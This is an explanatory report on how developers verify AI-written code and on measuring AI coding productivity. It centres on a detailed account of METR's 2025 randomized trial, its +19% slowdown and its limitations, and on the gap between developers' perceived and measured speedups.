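Running the code is the most common check in both surveys that asked about methods, and it is good at catching crashes and obviously wrong results. The faults it missed in Latif and colleagues' study included out-of-date software packages, two halves of a program that no longer used the same data format, and a fix that silently switched off the checks on user input. None of these caused a crash. In the online shop's case, running the corrected sales report on the sample orders would not have revealed the missing afternoon orders, but running it on the real March data and comparing the total with the payment records would have.

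A developer who reads the code can find faults that demonstrations don't trigger, such as the missing input checks. But the reader has to know what the code should do, and that information may not be in the file. When Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common theme was missing knowledge of the project (40.5% of those who found them harder). Reviewers have to supply that knowledge themselves. In 29.1% of the answers, reviewers described code that looked right but was wrong.

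Automated tests repeat the same check after every change with little effort, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the test, both can be wrong in the same way, as with the shop's test order, which had no time of day. Reviewers seem aware of this. For human code, 41.0% named tests of the risky behaviour as the evidence that most often satisfied them, but only 23.8% did for AI-written code.

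A colleague may know something the developer doesn't, but few people in either survey reported asking one.

Only 0.4% of the scientists asked another AI about the code, and another 2.8% asked the tool to explain its own code. AI review is much more common on GitHub, where projects can have an AI tool comment on every pull request. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests in projects that use coding agents. Those reviewed only by AI tools were merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those reviewed only by people. This doesn't prove that the AI reviews were worse, since people may choose to review changes they already want. But the AI comments were often of little use. Among 98 unmerged pull requests that only AI had reviewed, 60.2% had feedback that was at most 30% actionable.

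A second model can still find real faults, but if it gets only the diff, it has no more information about how the shop stores its orders than the colleague who approved the fix. An AI's explanation can also make the developer check less. One of Latif and colleagues' respondents wrote, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," about a change they skimmed and then merged because the model had confidently listed all the special cases the code supposedly handled.

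### Pull requests without a recorded review

GitHub keeps a public record of who commented on and approved each pull request, so researchers can look for reviews without relying on developers' memories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% had been reviewed only by AI tools, and 15.9% had a person visibly taking part. Of the comments by people, 28% gave the agent instructions rather than reviewing its code.

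These figures include pull requests that nobody merged, so they don't mean that 61% of agents' code entered projects unread. An unreviewed pull request may have sat open until someone closed it. A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without commenting also leaves no record of a review, which must be common in small projects.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) has the closest measure of merges without review, which counts projects. Among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Most of the shift was towards projects that reviewed every agent-written change. The equivalent share for human-written changes stayed about the same. Agent-written changes were still reviewed less often than human-written ones.

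A recorded review may still be shallow. In every month of the study, the typical agent-written pull request was merged faster than the typical human one, perhaps because agents get simpler tasks or because reviewers spend less time on agents' work. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human code. Both findings could hold if many agent-written changes are merged quickly and the ones people do review need more correction.

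### Asking about the last change

A company can measure how much its developers check AI-written code better than any of these surveys can, because it can ask about particular changes and compare the answers with its records. It should use the project's history to pick each developer's most recent change that contains AI-written code. O'Brien and colleagues let people choose their own example, and people may choose one that was memorable or went well.

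An interviewer can then open the change with the developer, ideally within a day or two, and ask:

1. What did you do to find out whether this was right?
2. Which of these files did you read, and was that before or after you ran the code?
3. Which tests did you run, and who or what wrote them?
4. Did a colleague or another AI tool look at it, and what did they find?
5. Which parts did you leave unchecked?

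The open question comes first so that a list of methods doesn't prompt the answer. The last question is worded as if unchecked code were normal, which makes it easier to admit to. For the same reason, managers shouldn't see individual answers. Asking developers how confident they are in their checking is of little use, because the confidence of the scientists O'Brien and colleagues studied wasn't reliably related to the methods they reported. The interviewer should also note how much harm a fault in the change could do, so that skimming a chart script doesn't count the same as skimming a change to payment code.

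The company should then compare some of the answers with what the developers did, because people who know what they ought to do don't always do it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them write code with an AI assistant. None put security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant risks in the interview.

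Agent logs, test records and pull request comments can confirm many answers. Where they show nothing, the interviewer can watch a few developers at work, though developers will probably take more care than usual if they know someone is watching. Latif and colleagues also asked each developer they observed to explain, fix or change part of the program midway through the session. Those who had written or deliberately read the code went straight to the right file, and three others couldn't find it. However, two developers who had typed almost none of their code did just as well, because their team's shared instructions had made the agent use a structure they already knew. Finding the right file is therefore good evidence that a developer understands the code, but weaker evidence that they read this change.

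Suppose 40 of 50 developers say they read all of their last change. The company picks 12 of the 40 at random and finds good evidence that nine of them did. If the same share holds for the rest, the company would find good evidence for about 30 of the 50 developers, or 60%, compared with the 80% who said they read it all. Because the sample is small, that 30 could be anywhere from 19 to 36 with the usual 95% margin of error. The other three developers in the sample may have read the code on a screen that keeps no log, so the company should ask them before concluding that they didn't read it.

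## Measuring speed by random assignment: the 2025 METR trial

Comparing the tasks developers did with AI to those they did by hand is an unreliable way to measure how much time AI saves, because developers choose when to use it. They might use it only for dull, easy work or only when they are stuck, and either habit would distort the comparison (a selection effect).

With random assignment, chance decides whether a developer may use AI for each task, instead of the developer. Over many tasks, those done with AI and those done without it should be about equally hard, so any large difference in average time should come from the AI. METR used this method in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

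### How the trial worked

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average developer had made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour and took them through these steps:

1. The developer lists real tasks that they want to do in their project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and tries to break larger ones into pieces of two hours or less.
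2. For each task, the developer forecasts how long it would take with AI and how long it would take without it.
3. METR flips a simulated coin for each task, which decides whether the developer may use AI.
4. The developer works through the tasks in any order while recording their screen.
5. The developer submits each result as a pull request and makes any changes that the reviewer asks for.
6. The developer reports how much time they actively spent before and after the review. Three days of waiting for a reviewer count as zero.

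One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given the text "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it wrongly counted the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes and made no changes after review.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, for which METR supplied subscriptions and basic training. On the other tasks, they couldn't use any generative AI, including completion tools, but could still use search engines. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In 16.4% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR analysed, the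 developer didn't use AI at all.

Developers had to define their tasks before the coin flip. Suppose Tom, from the online shop, had written his list afterwards. He might have put down "rebuild the reports page" when he could use AI and "correct the date in the March report" when he couldn't. The AI tasks would then have taken longer because they were bigger.

Setting the tasks in advance also avoids a problem with counting output. Some earlier trials counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can increase both without more work getting done, if it writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pull requests. In METR's trial, the amount of work was largely settled before anyone knew whether AI would be involved.

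### Calculating the change in completion time

Becker and colleagues defined the change in completion time as:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A result of −50% means tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means they take twice as long. The headline result was +19%. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an early and detailed commentary on the trial, calls this a 19% decrease in productivity, but the decrease is about 16%, because a developer who needs 1.19 hours for an hour's work completes 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 of it in one hour.

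Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. On average, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, a much larger gap than the headline figure. Becker and colleagues explain that the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Before the flips, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference that size could easily arise by chance, but it makes AI look slower than it was.

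An invented example with four tasks shows how to correct for this:

| Task | Forecast without AI | Coin flip | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | AI forbidden | 60 minutes |
| B | 100 minutes | AI forbidden | 100 minutes |
| C | 80 minutes | AI allowed | 96 minutes |
| D | 100 minutes | AI allowed | 120 minutes |

Tasks took an average of 108 minutes with AI and 80 minutes without, so the raw change is 108 ÷ 80 − 1 = +35%. But the tasks done with AI, C and D, were bigger to begin with. Each took 1.2 times as long as forecast, while A and B took exactly as long as forecast, so the change corrected for task size is +20%.

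With real data the forecasts are never this exact, so Becker and colleagues used a regression, which finds the values that fit all the tasks best:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI tools and 0 if not. δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, and α accounts for any general tendency to guess too high or too low. The error term covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected. β is the effect of allowing AI on the time taken, for tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, the formula e^β − 1 is needed to convert β into a percentage change.

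In the four-task example, α is 0, δ is 1 and β is 0.182, which means tasks took 20% longer with AI allowed. In the trial, β was about 0.174, which means they took 19% longer.

The logarithms also make the regression work with ratios instead of minutes. Ten extra minutes on a 20-minute task count as much as an extra hour on a two-hour task, so a few very long tasks can't dominate the result. This probably explains part of the gap between the two figures, because dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of forecast difficulty (116 ÷ 106) still leaves a slowdown of about 22%.

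This method works even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Developers made them before the coin flip, so a developer who always guesses too low does so for both groups of tasks, and the error cancels out. The forecasts only need to distinguish big tasks from small ones, and they did this fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The data therefore fit a 2% slowdown, which nobody would notice, about as well as a 39% slowdown, which would stretch five days of work to about seven. Zero effect lies just outside the interval.

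### Where the time went

METR hired programmers to watch the screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. They labelled 128 recordings. Becker and colleagues then left out those that showed cheating, were partly broken or had a length more than 20% different from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours. Of these recordings, 44 were of tasks with AI allowed.

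With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and less reading or searching for information. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for the AI (4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (9%). One developer said he went on Twitter while he waited. Developers also spent somewhat more time idle, with nothing happening on the screen.

Reviewing and waiting can't account for the whole slowdown. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it, then at those percentages the developer spends about 11 minutes reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes waiting. That total of 16 minutes is less than the extra 19, even before counting the time saved on writing code. Prompting and idle time must make up much of the rest.

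The percentages come mostly from shorter tasks, because METR had the shorter recordings labelled first. According to Newman, the percentages leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. A developer who spent a whole afternoon on a failed attempt with AI might have divided that time quite differently.

The 9% also does not cover all the verification that developers did. Testing and debugging had a separate label, which applied to both human-written and AI-written code. If a developer accepted an AI change and then spent ten minutes running tests on it, those minutes counted as testing.

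Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, according to usage data from the 13 developers whose subscriptions METR had paid for. Rejected results still took time, because the developer had to write the prompt, wait for the output and read it. One developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

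The developers also spent time on the code they accepted. All of them said they had needed to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, that six probably didn't, and that the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They treat all these judgements as tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to give reliable answers when split into many small groups.

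The first likely cause of the slowdown is that developers expected too much of AI. They forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. AI use was optional, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the worst result should have been no change in speed. Their overestimate explains why they kept using the tools, but not why the tools slowed them down.

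Another factor is how well the developers knew their projects. From halfway through the trial, they rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5 before the coin flip. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Developers who already knew what to change had much less to gain from AI, but it could help a lot when the work was new to them. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time, estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

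The projects were also large and complicated. Developers described the AI making strange changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. One thought that the restructuring his task required was too big for the AI, and that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on what developers said, because METR had no comparison group working on small, new projects.

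The acceptance figures suggest that the AI's output was often not good enough to use. Some of it failed in ways that automated tests wouldn't catch. In a small follow-up with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but couldn't be added to the project as it was, because the tests were incomplete, the formatting broke the project's rules or the code was generally of poor quality. A developer on a project with strict standards has to fix these problems before a reviewer will approve the change.

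Lastly, developers relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One described a line that had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. He knew this because he knew the data the code would handle, and he found it very hard to explain to the model. The online shop's sales report has the same problem, since the agent and both people missed that orders have a time of day. METR's developers, by contrast, often knew such facts, so they spotted the AI's mistakes and spent time correcting them.

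These causes overlap a good deal, and the trial can't separate them. For example, an old, large project is likely to have more unwritten rules, and a developer who has worked on it for years will know more of them.

### Other possible explanations

Some of the unclear explanations would make the slowdown less of a loss. Developers might have done more work on each task when they had AI, such as adding tests or handling rare cases they would otherwise have ignored. They did write 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than the others, while this explanation would predict a larger one.

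Developers might also have traded speed for comfort. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many would have continued just because they misjudged their speed. A company might reasonably accept slower work if it leaves its developers less tired, but METR's main result measures only time.

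The code developers submitted does not seem to have been worse when they used AI. If it had been, reviewers should have sent more of it back. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but this difference could be due to chance, and METR's staff saw no drop in quality when they read the pull requests. Most of the checking in these projects seems to have happened before developers submitted their code. Where reviewers are less strict, developers might well finish sooner and leave faults for others to find.

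Becker and colleagues had better evidence against some of the other explanations, including the idea that switching to Cursor from a familiar editor had slowed people down. Among developers who used similar editors with and without AI, tasks still took 24% longer with AI.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown was that developers had used AI on tasks where it was forbidden. METR found this in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of such tasks. It had also dropped one developer for widespread cheating and excluded his tasks. The few remaining cases could hardly have caused the slowdown. If AI did slow developers down, using it secretly would have slowed the AI-forbidden tasks too, making the measured slowdown smaller.

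### A small sample

The trial had only 16 developers, who contributed between 2 and 28 tasks each. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down three quarters of them. DX's *Unpacking METR findings* features an interview with one of the exceptions, Quentin Anthony, who trains AI models, started using AI coding tools early and got faster with them in the trial. With about 15 tasks per developer, divided between two conditions, some developers would appear to speed up by luck alone, so their speedups may not come from anything they did differently.

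The average is only slightly more reliable. Becker and colleagues recalculated its uncertainty in several ways, and most gave similar intervals. One method, which accounted for the role of chance in which developers took part, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval already started at +2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero.

The uncertainty is larger for other settings, because a trial with different developers, projects and instructions might give quite a different result, and a single trial can't show how different. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an independent reanalysis, uses an estimate of that variation from collections of medical and economic trials. The result hardly changes for METR's own developers and tasks, but the probability of a slowdown on average across many such trials is only between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.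 These probabilities are rough, since medical trials may be a poor guide to how much programming trials differ, but they are still a good reason not to treat +19% as a general property of early AI tools.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, raises a more basic objection to the statistics. The calculation treats each task as a separate experiment, but one task can affect the next because developers get tired or get better at using the tool. They also chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. If they did the AI-forbidden tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI-allowed tasks would look slower than they should.

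Becker and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. No developer reported choosing the order that way, but METR didn't observe how the developers planned their days. Recht would have preferred plain averages to a regression with a precise interval. His point about precision is fair, but the plain averages show a larger slowdown, 34%, so the regression didn't create the effect.

METR has since released the data, and Reinhart (2025) has turned them into a statistics exercise, *Effect of AI on programming productivity*. One of its questions is whether a model should let the effect of AI vary by developer. METR's main regression doesn't, so its +19% is an average across people whom AI may have affected very differently.

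### Little experience with Cursor

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, although 93% had used language models. Perhaps they were slow because they were still learning Cursor.

If inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown, developers who already knew it should have done better, but their slowdown was about the same. Developers should also have improved as the trial went on, but the slowdown stayed about the same when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first AI-allowed task, first two, and so on up to the first eight. They also saw no clear improvement over developers' first 50 hours of using Cursor.

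The paper's data beyond 50 hours of Cursor use came from one developer, who was about 25% faster with AI. Many people took this as a hint that skilled users benefit. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

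There is good evidence that a few more weeks of practice wouldn't have removed the slowdown. The trial provides very little evidence about developers with a thousand hours of practice, because it included none. Developers who use AI for everything may also get slower without it, which would make AI look more helpful in a trial even if they had become no faster with it.

### Self-reported time

METR measured speed using times that the developers reported themselves, and these developers misjudged how AI had affected their speed. Their misjudgment is only a weak reason to doubt the times, because noting that a task took 70 minutes is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. Errors in the reported times would bias the result only if they differed between tasks with and without AI.

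Becker and colleagues checked the developers' reported times against screen recordings. For the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. Any errors in the reported times were therefore similar whether or not AI was allowed.

For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the pull request by the end of the trial, so Becker and colleagues filled in the average time for changes after review. To see how much this mattered, they first assumed an hour of changes for each of these tasks with AI forbidden and none for those with AI allowed, then the reverse. The slowdown was 14% under the first assumption and 23% under the second, so even an extreme error in the filled-in times would not have changed the conclusion.

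### Participants who knew which tasks allowed AI

METR's developers always knew whether they had AI, and that could have changed how they worked. Drug trials can avoid this problem by giving some patients a dummy pill, so that patients don't know whether they are taking the drug, but there is no dummy version of a coding assistant.

The developers might have tried harder on tasks without AI, to prove that they could beat it. Newman argues that this enthusiasm should fade as each developer works through about 15 tasks, and that the slowdown should have faded too, but it didn't. This is a good argument against early excitement as the explanation, but a weaker one against a steady difference in concentration, for example if developers were more absorbed when they wrote the code themselves. That difference could also be a real effect of AI on their work rather than a flaw in the trial.

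Developers might instead have used AI more than they normally would, because they knew the trial was about AI. METR had told them to use it only as much as they found helpful, but several admitted to overdoing it at times. Newman reports that developers who said they used AI normally did 70 of the tasks, and those who were experimenting or using as much AI as possible did the other 176. The normal users had a smaller slowdown, but AI still didn't make them faster. Overuse may explain part of the 19% slowdown.

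METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. It had considered paying a bonus for each finished task but feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards to earn more. Hourly pay could have made developers slower on every task, but it would have produced a false slowdown from AI only if they dawdled more on the tasks with AI.

### Tasks that developers held back

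Random assignment can balance only the tasks that developers submit. One participant has since written that he kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work on new features because it was hard to describe as a neat task, though AI might have saved him more time there.

The comparison is still fair, because the tasks he did submit were randomly assigned. But the result only applies to the kind of task that developers were willing to do without AI. If others made similar choices, AI would have looked better across all their work than it did in the trial.

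METR's evidence on this is mixed. In interviews, developers called the tasks completely standard, though one said they were typical but on the small side. Small, well-defined tasks might have suited the AI, but they might have suited an expert even better. METR can't measure tasks that nobody submitted or people who never signed up. Nobody mentioned dependence on AI as a reason for declining, though one developer said afterwards that they probably wouldn't take part again if they had to do half their work without it.

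After the coin flip, developers also failed to finish seven tasks with AI forbidden and six with AI allowed, and they deliberately dropped another 24, most often because a task had turned out to be too hard. If they had mainly given up on hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining AI-forbidden tasks would have been easier, making AI look slower than it was. But the unfinished tasks were almost evenly split, and developers who had finished all of theirs still took 21% longer with AI. For the 24 dropped tasks, METR had to rely on the developers' explanations and its own reading of the tasks. METR found no sign in either that AI was the reason.

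### Tools from early 2025

Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025. In the recordings with AI allowed, they mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat in 48%, and usually worked with the AI on one problem at a time. They rarely handed a whole task to an agent and started on the next one, which many developers now do.

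The +19% therefore applies to those tools, not to the tools of late 2026, which can often finish a day's programming on their own. Better models could be expected to reduce two of the five likely causes of the slowdown, unreliable output and trouble with large projects. A lack of unwritten knowledge is harder to fix with a better model alone, because an agent can't read what nobody has recorded, though it can search the project's history or ask.

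Becker and colleagues already expected in 2025 that people would overgeneralise their result. They write that it doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and that it is compatible with large speed-ups on small, new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know. METR (2025) describes how its staff debated whether to announce that AI had slowed these developers down or to report only that the developers' expectations had been wrong, without emphasising the direction.

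In February 2026, METR wrote that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. METR couldn't say how much more, because when it tried to repeat the trial, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

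## Judging developers' own estimates of their speed

Developers in METR's 2025 trial predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, so their later estimate was off by 39 percentage points.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. They read a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and were paid more for more accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Both groups were further off than the developers. Because none of the experts had done the tasks, how it feels to program with AI can't explain their mistake.

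Some of the experts' optimism may have come from earlier research. In an experiment with 95 developers, GitHub's own researchers found that those with Copilot took about 55% less time to build a simple web server. *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-written software, notes that this single exercise produced the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers (*Vibe Coding* (2026)). An expert could easily have arrived at 39% by starting from 55% and lowering it for harder projects, but nobody asked the experts how they reached their predictions.

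### Estimating the length of a task

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was forbidden. It may seem odd that the same people could be so wrong about AI, but a correlation isn't affected by an error that applies to every task in the same proportion. In this invented example, the developer expects AI to cut each task by 24%, and it lengthens each one by 19%:

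| Time without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 23 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 46 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 91 minutes | 143 minutes |

The forecasts have the tasks in the right order and proportion, so the correlation is almost exactly 1, but every forecast is more than a third too low. So a company that finds its developers are good at planning their week can't conclude that they are also good at judging how AI affects their speed.

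Developers get plenty of practice at estimating how long tasks take, because they learn the actual time whenever they finish one, but they get no such feedback on how much time AI saves them.

### Why developers might overestimate AI

A developer who fixes a bug with AI in 70 minutes doesn't find out how long the fix would have taken by hand. Redoing it by hand wouldn't tell them, because they would already know the solution. This applies to both the trial and ordinary work, and it explains how a wrong belief can survive months of experience. It doesn't explain why the belief was too favourable to AI, because if developers had only been guessing, their errors should have gone in both directions and partly cancelled out.

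Developers' expectations could push their guesses in one direction. Their average estimate moved only from 24% to 20% during the trial, as would happen if they had mostly repeated their forecast. In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that a much-anticipated tool can make people feel more productive without making them so. This explanation is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to give randomly chosen developers different expectations of the same tool, which METR didn't do.

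Work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time. The most relevant experiment studied IT administrators, not developers. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) had 181 freelancers solve simulated problems with sign-ins and devices. A randomly chosen half could use Security Copilot, an AI assistant from Microsoft, where both researchers work. The group with Copilot took about 18 minutes (30%) less and was equally accurate. They also found the work less draining, rating it 21 out of 100 on average, compared with 37 in the other group.

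When Bono and Xu asked the Copilot users how much time it had saved them, 64.5% said more than 20 minutes and 41.9% said more than 30. Some may have been right, since 18 minutes is an average, but it is hard to believe that so many saved over 30. Unlike METR's developers, they were right that AI had made them faster, but they seem to have exaggerated by how much. Bono and Xu think the overestimates fit with people enjoying the tool. They didn't report whether the users who found the work least draining also overestimated the most. Finding that they did would be better evidence that ease caused the overestimates.

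METR's data give little support to the idea that developers failed to notice time passing when they used AI. If they had, they should have reported too little time for tasks with AI, and the slowdown should have looked smaller in their reports than in the screen recordings. It was almost the same in both. But developers could look at a clock when they reported their times, whereas they estimated AI's overall effect from memory after the trial, so how easy the work felt could have influenced only that estimate. Researchers could test this by hiding the clock, asking developers after each task how long it took and how hard it felt, and comparing the answers with a recording.

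Developers may also leave out the time they spend waiting for the AI, especially if they read something else meanwhile. But a developer who forgot the roughly 5 minutes of waiting in a 119-minute task would remember 114 minutes and should still conclude that AI had slowed them down. If they also forgot the time spent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, they would remember about 104 minutes. Waiting would have to take many times longer to account for the whole gap.

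Lastly, typing is the most visible part of programming, and AI does a lot of it. If METR's developers judged their speed by how soon code appeared on the screen, AI would have seemed fast even when checking and repairing that code took up all the time it had saved. A Copilot user told Stray and colleagues that he now gets "a solution to try faster", which is not the same as finishing sooner. This explanation is also conjecture, because Becker and colleagues recorded how developers spent their time, but not which parts of it they had in mind when estimating their speed. Asking developers for separate estimates of the time to a first draft and to a finished change would show whether the error lies in the second.

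### Signs of the same gap elsewhere

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. In its report, METR says its own 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that has compared developers' estimates with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. The direct evidence for the gap between developers' estimates and measured results therefore comes from 16 people. Other research can show only whether estimates tend to be more favourable than measurements.

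They do tend to be. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review, collected 167 results from studies of AI assistants and developer productivity and sorted them by direction:

| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived by developers (90 results) | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Measured objectively (77 results) | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

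The difference is statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because many results came from the same papers. The two rows also cover different people and outcomes, and they count only the direction of each result, so they can't show how wrong any developer was. The review is good evidence that perceptions are more positive than measurements, but more than half of the measured results were positive too, so it provides no evidence that AI usually slows developers down.

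Part of the difference may come from how the questions are worded. Wittig and colleagues point out that many surveys ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may have noticed no change or may have become slower, and the answer doesn't show which, so surveys like this can hardly produce a negative result.

In their study of NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public body, Stray and colleagues let Copilot users rate the change in their productivity from a major decrease to a major increase. None of the 25 users chose a decrease. The researchers compared these answers with the developers' commits from the year before Copilot arrived and the year after. The number of commits didn't change significantly, and the lines of code that users added rose only from 188 to 200 a week. Some users who committed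 less often than before still felt more productive.

The correlation between the change in developers' commits and the change they felt in their productivity was 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. But with only 25 people, a correlation would need to be about 0.4 to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Commits are also a poor measure of speed, because a developer who solves the same problems faster, or solves harder ones, may commit no more often. The study shows that feeling productive and committing more are different things, but it can't show that these developers were wrong about their speed.

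Copilot users at NAV IT committed code more than twice as often as their colleagues, but they had already done so before they got Copilot. A manager who compared the two groups only afterwards could have wrongly credited the tool with a difference that came from who had volunteered to use it.

Liking a tool is not a good sign that it saves time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but said it saved them half an hour a week or less.

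These estimates are modest, which suggests that developers don't always make large claims for AI. However, the highest answer available was "2+ hours per week", so someone who believed that Copilot saved them two days couldn't report that. The range of answers may also have made an hour seem like a lot.

METR's survey let people give much larger answers. The median respondent believed that AI had made them three times as fast, enough to do 120 hours of work in a 40-hour week. The respondents were software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, so they probably had more capable tools than many of the engineers at BNY Mellon. They were probably also unusually keen on AI, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

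METR also asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become with AI. It worded the question in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The first version asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. The third asked about the fraction of the value, and METR designed it to match the first, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half. Many people's answers didn't match, so they may not have had a settled figure in mind.

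METR looked closely at the seven people who answered "at least 10 times" to two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of the tools. METR thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one case, and even there it suspected that the gain was in the amount of work rather than its value. These seven are extreme cases, so they provide little evidence about the typical respondent.

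METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Their work may be different, but they also know better than most people how wrong the developers' estimates were in the 2025 trial. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made its staff's answers more accurate, though it may instead have made them too cautious. If knowing about one trial can change people's answers that much, those answers depend on more than their experience with the tools.

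Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's trial held a similar belief about their speed in the same period. They thought AI let them finish in 20% less time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were wrong. The people and the questions were different, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong. Still, agreement between surveys is not enough to show that an estimate is right.

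### From faster tasks to total output

Even an accurate estimate of speed can mislead if it covers only part of the job. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of a developer's work by a factor of *s*, and the rest, such as meetings and design, takes as long as before. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* hours, so the overall speed-up is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

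If programming takes up half of a developer's time and AI makes programming three times as fast, what used to be an hour's work now takes 40 minutes, with 30 spent on other tasks and 10 on programming. Overall, the developer works only 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 times as fast.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
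| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The last column is the limit on the overall speedup, 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If programming is only half the job, a coding tool can at most double the speed of the whole job.

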